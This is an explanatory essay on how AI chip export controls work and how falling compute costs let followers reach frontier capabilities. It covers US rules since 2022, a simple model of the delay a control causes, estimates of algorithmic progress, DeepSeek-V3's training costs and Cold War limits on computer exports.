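# How General-Purpose Technologies Spread Below the Frontier Despite Export Controls

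## Export controls and the gap between frontier and follower

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long used such laws to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by restricting sales of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

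Export controls usually cover only the most advanced versions of a technology and leave older ones on open sale. But the most advanced version keeps changing, and a machine that only a government laboratory could once afford may later be sold in an ordinary shop. How long, then, does such a control protect anything?

The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. For AI, that usually means the best models that companies have released to the public. A follower is a country, company or group that reaches the same capability later, and the lag is how much later. If the best American model first passes a test in January and the best Chinese model first passes it in August, the lag at that level of capability is seven months.

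### General-purpose technologies

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). Such a technology is pervasive (many industries use it as an input) and has room to keep improving. It also has what they called innovational complementarities, meaning that as the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Faster computers, for instance, help people design cars and search for drugs. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's examples of general-purpose technologies were the steam engine, the electric motor, and, in their own time, semiconductors and computers. AI fits the definition about as well as any of these.

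General-purpose technologies are harder to deny to a rival than purely military ones. Only governments buy ballistic missiles, few firms can build them, and a country that refuses to sell them gives up little trade. Fast processors, by contrast, have millions of lawful buyers. A ban broad enough to keep them from an army also keeps them from hospitals, carmakers and video game players, and the exporting country's firms lose those sales. Because the technology keeps improving, a performance limit set at today's frontier may fall in the middle of the market a few years later.

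The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes most of the country's export rules, had difficulty separating AI chips from other chips because the graphics processor in a gaming computer does the same kind of arithmetic as the processor in an AI data centre. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore exempts a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, provided that its performance stays below a set level. The exemption protects ordinary trade, but it makes the rule depend on what the manufacturer intends and advertises as well as on the chip's performance.

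Export controls are also less effective when a product has many suppliers. If one country refuses to sell and another makes something just as good, the first country loses a sale and the buyer is barely affected. Officials use the term foreign availability when a comparable product is sold by suppliers the control does not bind. During the public comments on the first AI chip rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls as narrow as its security aims allowed.

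The case for controlling AI chips rests largely on how few companies supply them, even though they have many uses. Companies all over the world want the best chips, but only a handful can design them, fewer can manufacture them, and the machines for making them come from a small number of firms in the United States and allied countries. That makes leading AI chips easier to withhold than most general-purpose goods, at least while supply stays this concentrated.

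### How a control works

US export controls start from the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item an entry with a code. The entry for AI chips, 3A090, sets a control threshold, the technical performance above which an export can need a licence, depending on its destination. The strictest treatment applies to a group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

The exporter then applies for the licence, and the bureau and other agencies review the application under a policy they have already announced. They may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or judge each case on its merits. This choice can matter as much as the threshold. The United States opened the way for sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, to China while keeping the chip on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing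 Commodities* (2026) only replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

A list entry covers an item regardless of who wants it, while other controls depend on the buyer or the purpose. End-user controls apply to particular organisations, most of them on a register called the Entity List, and an exporter may need a licence to send them even ordinary goods. End-use controls apply to a purpose, whoever the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), for instance, requires a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. Such controls are only as effective as the exporter's knowledge of the customer, so the bureau's 2023 rule added five "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller ask further questions.

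US controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for an item that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. Without such rules, the controls would miss most AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make them.

The threshold for AI chips uses a measure called total processing performance. The official definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

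total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The score is therefore trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. Including the bit length stops a manufacturer from getting a lower score by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

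A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top tier of the entry. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company made for the Chinese market, falls below the line of 4,800. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, describes the H200 as six times as powerful. Dividing the H200's score of 15,832 by six gives about 2,600 for the H20, a little over half the limit.

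That estimate is probably slightly too high, because the rule also tests performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau looks at density because a buyer who cannot get one large chip might link several small ones. A chip that scores only 1,600 is still in the top tier if its density is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier covers chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6. A chip that scores 2,400 can avoid this tier only by being larger than 1,500 square millimetres, and no manufacturer can print a single piece of silicon that big with current machines. A company that wants to sell a data-centre chip outside the control therefore has to stay under 2,400. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, so its true score is likely just below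 2,400, which would put the H200's score closer to seven times the H20's than six.

Total processing performance leaves out some things that matter for AI, above all how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a memory limit when it set the terms for the H200. Case-by-case review applies to chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The bureau seems to have set these limits to fit products already on the market. The MI325X, a rival chip from AMD that the rule also names, scores 20,800 by Introl's figures.

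### Denial, delay and lead

People defend export controls with three aims, and they often move from one to another without noticing. Denial means the follower never gets the capability, or at least not within any period that matters. Delay means the follower gets it later than it otherwise would have. Keeping a lead means the follower stays behind the frontier, wherever the frontier is, even if it eventually gets everything the leader has today.

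A hypothetical example shows how denial, delay, lag and lead differ. Suppose the frontier reaches some level of capability in January 2027. A follower would reach the same level in July 2027 without an export control, but reaches it in January 2028 with one. The control has failed to deny the follower the capability, but has delayed it by six months. The follower's total lag is twelve months, because it would have trailed by six months anyway. The leader is still ahead in January 2028 if the frontier kept advancing during 2027; otherwise, the follower has caught up.

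The effect of an export control is how much longer the follower lags behind the frontier than it would have without the control. Nobody can observe the lag without the control, so the length of the actual lag can't by itself prove whether the control works.

The official documents contain all three aims. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the language of denial, describing its chip controls as critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced arms. The same passage refers to keeping a lead, citing a law under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. When companies complained that the first rule had taken effect too quickly, the bureau answered in terms of delay, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking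 equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The clearest official statement of how large a lead the United States wanted came on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first AI chip rule. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit in Washington that the country had previously used a "sliding scale" under which it needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said this was no longer enough, and that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

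Under a sliding scale, the government raises the threshold as the frontier advances, so each generation of chips is meant to go on open sale once it is old enough. A government that wants the largest possible lead, by contrast, has no reason to raise the threshold. The October 2023 rule set a performance threshold of 4,800, which was unchanged in February 2025 although the best chips had improved.

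Sullivan's reason for the change was close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology. He called computing one of a few families of technology that are "force multipliers", because progress in it feeds progress nearly everywhere else. That same property makes a general-purpose technology hard to withhold and a lead in it worth having. Sullivan also saw a use for controls that went beyond keeping a lead and some way towards denial. He said the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that controls might over time "degrade" an adversary's abilities on the battlefield.

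The H200 decision looks like a partial return to the sliding scale. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to consider sales of a strong chip while more powerful ones stay under a presumption of denial. The bureau said its extra conditions were meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is a much more modest goal than keeping the largest possible lead.

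### US controls on AI since 2022

The controls have expanded over time, though "in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster put it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main steps were these:

- October 2022: The bureau restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, of equipment for making advanced chips, and of items for supercomputers.
- October 2023: It simplifies the chip thresholds, adds performance density, and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
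- December 2024: It adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, along with more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for the trained parameters of some AI models.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, then agrees in August to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue.
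- May 2025: The bureau announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra recorded; the rule on case-by-case review follows in January 2026.
- June 2026: The government places export controls on two AI models from the American company Anthropic, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*; by 1 July it has agreed to lift them, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.
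- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The controls on Chinese companies have changed repeatedly. A Chinese firm could buy the H20 freely in March 2025 but needed a licence in May. By the following January, it had some prospect of buying the much stronger H200. Any estimate of what the controls achieved has to specify which ones were in force at the time.

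### Two meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion", a word in the name of the January 2025 rule, has two meanings. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. Here, diffusion means that more countries and companies gain a capability. Economists often use the word to mean that people in an economy start using a technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant this second process when they wrote that general-purpose technologies "spread throughout the economy" as they improve. It is clearer to call the first process spread and the second adoption.

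A country may have a laboratory that matches the AI frontier while its army still plans on paper, and another may use foreign AI in every office without having such a laboratory. Chip controls can also affect the development and use of AI differently. Training a model takes a large amount of compute (processing power) for a limited time, but companies and government offices across an economy need compute every day to use it, and more as the number of users grows. A follower could therefore match the leader's models within months and still have too few chips to run them widely.

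## Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year

Controls on AI chips leave a follower with less compute than it wants, but the shortage matters less each year for any capability that already exists, because the compute and money needed to reach it keep falling. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and models who gains when costs fall.

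### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two steps. A developer turns money into compute, and then turns compute into a trained model:

compute budget = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(compute budget)

The function f_h is hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a given number of operations yields, provided that the developer has enough training data. Putting the two equations together gives

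performance = f_a(f_h(investment)) = f_c(investment),

where f_c is the overall efficiency with which money becomes performance. Engineers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better training methods, so f_h and f_a both improve over time, and f_c improves with them.

Suppose $10 million buys a certain level of performance this year. Next year the same $10 million buys more, which is the performance effect. Since performance rises with spending, a developer can reach this year's level next year for less than $10 million, which is the access effect. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, both effects describe the same shift of the curve, with the performance effect measured upward and the access effect measured to the left.

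OpenAI's language model GPT-3 illustrates both effects. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, an example of the access effect. For the performance effect, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from the research group Epoch AI, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

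### Three developers and one capability

In this model, performance means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the language model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer who might want a given "Capability X": a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier; a secondary actor with a moderate budget, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products; and an individual with very little money. At the start, nobody can train a model good enough for Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. But the same improvements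 raise the performance that every budget buys, so by the time the individual reaches Capability X, the large investor has gone well past it and found other capabilities that nobody else can reach.

So a capability can spread to everyone even if the followers never catch up with the leader. In this model, a government cannot permanently deny Capability X to a rival, but it may be able to stay ahead.

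One of the strong assumptions behind this result is that every developer's spending stays constant. The leaders' spending has in fact risen rapidly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5 times a year and the growth in training compute at five times. This moves the frontier away faster, but it doesn't change when a follower can afford Capability X, which depends on the follower's own budget and on how fast costs fall. A follower with a flat budget could therefore gain every old capability on schedule and still be further behind each year.

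Another assumption is that everyone gets each efficiency improvement at the same time, but frontier companies now keep many of theirs secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which they probably get for less than anyone else does. If a secret method halves the leader's costs, followers pay twice as much for the same capability until someone leaks or rediscovers the method. Chip controls deliberately create a similar inequality by keeping followers from the latest improvements in f_h.

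Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that developers can use only the models they train themselves. A follower who can rent, download or steal someone else's model doesn't need to pay for training or wait for it to get cheaper. The leader keeps its advantage only while extra performance is still useful.

### How long a control delays a follower

A small extension of the paper's model gives a rough estimate of how much delay an export control causes, which the paper does not calculate. The estimate is only an illustration, with smoother curves and rounder numbers than any real case.

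Suppose that a capability costs R times what a follower can spend today. Each year the cost falls by a factor g while the follower's budget grows by a factor b, so after t years the follower is short by a factor of R / (gb)^t. It can afford the capability once this has fallen to 1, which takes

t = ln R / ln(gb) years.

Now a control multiplies the follower's cost by k, because it has to use weaker chips or pay a smuggler's prices. It starts out short by a factor of kR instead of R, and the wait becomes ln(kR) / ln(gb). Since ln(kR) is ln k plus ln R, subtracting the old wait from the new one leaves

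added delay = ln k / ln(gb).

If the control makes everything ten times as expensive (k = 10), costs fall by a factor of three each year (g = 3) and the follower's budget stays flat (b = 1), the added delay is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The delay falls to about 1.5 years if the budget grows by half each year (b = 1.5), and to about one year if it grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, as frontier training costs have.

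The delay does not depend on R, so it is the same for a capability the follower could nearly afford and for one far beyond its budget. The delay grows with the logarithm of the cost increase. Raising the follower's costs a hundredfold instead of tenfold is presumably much harder for the government imposing the control, but it only doubles the delay, from 2.1 years to 4.2.

Epoch AI has estimated the performance per dollar of the main AI chips from their peak speed and typical purchase prices. In early 2024 the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100 and H200. By the third quarter of 2025 it offered about a seventh as much as Nvidia's newer GB300. So for a follower that could buy nothing better than the H20, k rose from about 3 to about 7. With g = 3 and a flat budget, that would lengthen the delay from 1.0 years to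 1.8.

These values are rough. Peak speed leaves out memory, where the H20 is strong, so the chip is better for running models than the comparison suggests. A follower may also have other chips. The direction of change is more reliable. A fixed control threshold kept the H20's performance per dollar nearly flat over those two years while the best chips improved.

When that happens, the control slows the follower's growth as well as raising its costs, and the delay is no longer the same for every capability. Suppose that the follower's yearly gain drops from gb to some smaller factor m. Leaving k aside, the wait becomes ln R / ln m, and

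added delay = ln R × (1/ln m − 1/ln(gb)).

The delay again depends on R, so it is longer for capabilities that are further away. If better algorithms cut costs threefold a year and better chips cut them by another factor of 1.5, costs fall by a factor of 4.5 a year in total. A follower stuck with the same chips gets only the threefold reduction. For a capability that costs ten times the follower's present budget, the control adds about 0.6 years. It adds 1.1 years at a hundred times the budget and 1.7 years at a thousand times. A static threshold therefore does little at first and more later, provided that the follower finds no other source of better chips.

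The formula also assumes that enough money can buy the compute. If a follower can't get enough chips at any price, k is effectively infinite, and the delay lasts until it finds another supplier or needs fewer chips. But some people argue that controls push followers to find efficiencies sooner, which would raise g and shorten the delay.

### How fast costs fall

The fall in cost, g, is the product of progress in hardware and progress in algorithms. Hardware progress is easier to measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, estimate that the performance per dollar of the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI finds somewhat faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over that period, performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle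 of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Estimates for algorithms are less certain, and the early ones came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu later found that the compute needed for a given level of performance on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, about a 2.5-fold drop each year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and their main estimate of about threefold a year became the usual figure.

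More recent work has mostly widened the range. Epoch AI's survey lists central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year and gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of 2 to 400 times a year by one method, with a median of about 10, but describes that method as quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times.

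The numbers disagree partly because of how researchers usually get them. They pick a level of capability, look for models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the requirement fell. Few models have both known training compute and a comparable score, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference between the two companies' methods as a month of progress implies a gain of 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million times, a year.

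*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of algorithmic progress and gets 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model, and the other three are for training. A factor of 2.5 seems a reasonable working figure for algorithms alone, though Epoch AI's estimate of 10 times a year is hard to rule out. Hardware adds 49% a year, which brings g to about 3.7 for a follower that can buy the latest chips.

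Followers may also do better than these averages. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists among its limitations that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. If so, a single number for algorithmic progress would understate the access effect.

Followers also have to pay to run their models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, though the programming data were too sparse to support much of a conclusion. The estimate is based on what each model cost to run on the tests, and includes only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any before them. Older estimates went as high as a factor of 1,000 a year,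 partly because they used the price per word of output and ignored that newer models write far more words before they answer.

Some of the fall in prices came from sellers cutting their profit margins. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving sellers little room for a markup. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms. That is close to the usual figure for training.

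The decline was very uneven, however. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models became larger and did more reasoning. A follower short of chips can therefore run last year's best model much more cheaply than the leader could a year earlier, but may still find this year's best too expensive to use widely.

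### Why small budgets gain less from better algorithms

To use a single figure for algorithmic progress is to assume that a new method helps everyone in the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing well-known improvements from a small language model, one at a time and then together, and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the change from an older design, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

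Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The team trained a series of Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a series of LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the team could explain, which totaled about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year.

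For a developer using only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold over the same period, or about 1.3 times a year. An Nvidia H200 at peak speed performs that many operations in ten seconds, so this is the scale of a student's experiment. The large totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 29 million parameters. The 2023 compute budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than those of the biggest experimental runs.

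Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reached a similar result by a different method. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public data sets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Over the six years, the best data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the best recipe by a factor of 3.7. Overall efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the usual figure. Any follower could have made the same gains because the data sets and recipes were public, although Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of data helps small models more than large ones.

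The delay depends heavily on the estimate of g. The table applies the formula to each estimate, assuming a control that multiplies costs by ten and a follower whose budget doesn't grow.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Factor per year (g) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, tiny runs | Training compute | about 1.3 | 8 to 9 years |
| Patel and Han, small runs | Training compute | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
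| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Training compute | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Mainly the compute to run a model | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model | 5 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training compute | 10 | 1.0 years |

A control could therefore hold back a university group or a small company for much longer than a large laboratory. China's leading developers are large laboratories that already train at scales where the Transformer is more efficient, so the slowest rates in the table don't apply to them. A control would hold them back if the next method worked only at a scale they can't reach. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers may not recognise such a method in small trials, because it may look mediocre or harmful. A follower can still learn what worked if the leader publishes it, but the leader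 now has less reason to do so.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to future gains for a follower that already uses modern methods. The efficiency of the latest designs relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2 times. If export controls stop such a follower's compute from growing, they may also slow its gains from algorithms.

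Other improvements work at any scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known advances into those that help only with a lot of compute and those that don't need it, then tested some of each in small models. Together, the advances that don't depend on compute improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, while the compute-dependent ones made the small models worse. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but can't stop all of it. That seems right, though a gain of 3.5 times from years of research is modest when a leader's training compute grows fivefold every year.

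### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known example of falling costs is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of processor time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. On a range of tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier that year.

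The report states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the cost of building a frontier laboratory. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. It put the total capital cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek shared its processors with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the controls began. A team worked for several months on one of the model's main innovations, a way of using less memory.

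A follower's cost depends on whether it can copy a published recipe. If it can, and it already has chips and engineers, it might repeat the training run for not far above $5.6 million. If it has to work out the recipe itself, it also has to pay for the rest of the laboratory. DeepSeek published both its methods and its model, which made the cheaper option available to others.

DeepSeek-V3 is still good evidence of falling costs. Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier model from the American company Meta, took eleven times as many chip-hours to train (30.84 million) on the better H100, and Sanderson and colleagues judge its performance comparable or worse. Much of the difference came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Sanderson and colleagues find that the design helps mainly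 at large scale, and DeepSeek was working at that scale. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations for each active parameter and each of the 14.8 trillion pieces of text in the training data), the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, some 250 times the computing budget that Gundlach and colleagues used to represent 2023.

DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence that chip controls don't work. The H800s it was trained on can do as many calculations per second as H100s and differ mainly in their slower links to other chips, so k was probably not far above 1 for DeepSeek. By the time the model made headlines in January 2025, the best chip Nvidia could sell to Chinese developers was the much weaker H20. The model's training cost doesn't show how DeepSeek would have fared with only H20s.

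### When extra performance stops being useful

In the basic model, the large investor stays ahead forever, but this changes if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. The leader stops near the ceiling, while the access effect keeps lowering the cost of getting there. Followers catch up one after another until the leader no longer has an advantage in performance.

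Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has learned everything it can about a task from its data, and most AI applications seem to be a long way from that. Practical ceilings, where a better model is no more useful for the task, are more common. If a voice-controlled device has to recognise only twenty commands, a model with a larger vocabulary adds nothing. The leader's model may be much better by every laboratory measure without being any more useful in that device.

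Export controls do the least good for capabilities that followers can already afford. A control that multiplies costs by ten might deter a hobbyist when a training run costs $1,000, but once the same run costs $5, the control only raises the price to $50. The formula still gives a delay of about two years, but it delays the date when the follower could first afford the capability, and that date has passed.

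Even without a hard ceiling, diminishing returns can narrow the gap. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the gap between the best model and one that runs on a fixed budget, in terms of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A simpler case is a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the avoidable part of the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, the follower has about 24% more avoidable loss than the leader, however large the two budgets are. The gap is therefore 0.24 when the leader's avoidable loss is 1.0, and shrinks to 0.12 when the leader's avoidable loss falls to 0.5.

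A smaller gap in loss can make the follower's model nearly as useful for some tasks, but for others the last few errors may be the ones that matter. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into software that people already use.

Contests are the main exception. In financial trading, a slightly faster program can take nearly all the profit, and in a lawsuit the side with the better argument wins even if both arguments are excellent. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage can bring outsized rewards in these zero-sum settings. A follower whose model is good enough for almost any other purpose can still lose every time to a leader whose model is slightly better.

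## How limits on computer exports were overtaken, from the Cold War to 2006

Western governments restricted computer exports by speed long before they restricted AI chips, and the results are well documented. In June 1991 the United States classed any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer. By early 2002 it allowed exports of computers almost a thousand times as fast to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence. The cost of computing was falling quickly then, as it is now, so the episode shows how falling costs affect a fixed threshold.

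### CoCom and the Soviet copies of IBM machines

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed unanimously on common lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Computers were on the list of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses.

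In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, the leading family of mainframe computers. A compatible machine could run programs that IBM's customers had already written. Smugglers took a System/360 apart, packed it in suitcases and brought it in through Poland. Soviet engineers worked to reverse engineer it from 1967 to 1972, and later copied a model from IBM's next family, the System/370.

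Copying gave the Soviet bloc its own line of IBM-compatible mainframes despite the embargo. But IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964 and the System/370 in 1970, so the first copies were a generation old when they appeared. Soviet users also had no contact with IBM, and their manuals were often unreliable. At one point the bloc was making only about 180 mainframes a year.

Soviet factories couldn't make processors as fast as Western ones, so designers tried to compensate by using many in one computer. The most powerful Soviet computer to enter series production was the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of computer export controls. It had ten processors and performed 94 million arithmetic operations a second. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak speed of 160 million.

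Goodman and colleagues judged the controls on the fastest computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and used it. It is hard to say how much CoCom contributed to the Soviet lag, because historians also blame central planning, political interference in science and the decision to depend on Western designs. The Soviet Union would probably have been well behind even without an embargo.

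### The MTOPS limit

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to communist countries. Then manufacturers around the world began making personal computers by the million, and nobody could keep track of them. In January 1985, the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, officials needed a way to tell a supercomputer from an ordinary machine.

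Japan had begun to make supercomputers, so in 1984 it and the United States agreed to control exports of a list of about ten models. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like total processing performance, the score now used for AI chips, the MTOPS rating combined a machine's peak speed with the length of the numbers it handled. It did not measure how well the machine ran real programs.

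The table shows how the limit rose. Its dates and levels come from Goodman and colleagues and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The first two figures are the speeds at which special controls on supercomputers began. The others are the speeds above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

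| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers help to develop nuclear weapons and missiles |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Match controls to the risk in each country |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Continuing advances in the computer industry |
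| August 2000 | 28,000 | Continuing advances in the computer industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rapid advances in computing capability |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers of this speed would soon be widely available |

The 1994 figure was a compromise. The Clinton administration had wanted 2,000 MTOPS as part of a plan to promote exports, but Japan would accept only 1,500. In 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian ones until August 2000.

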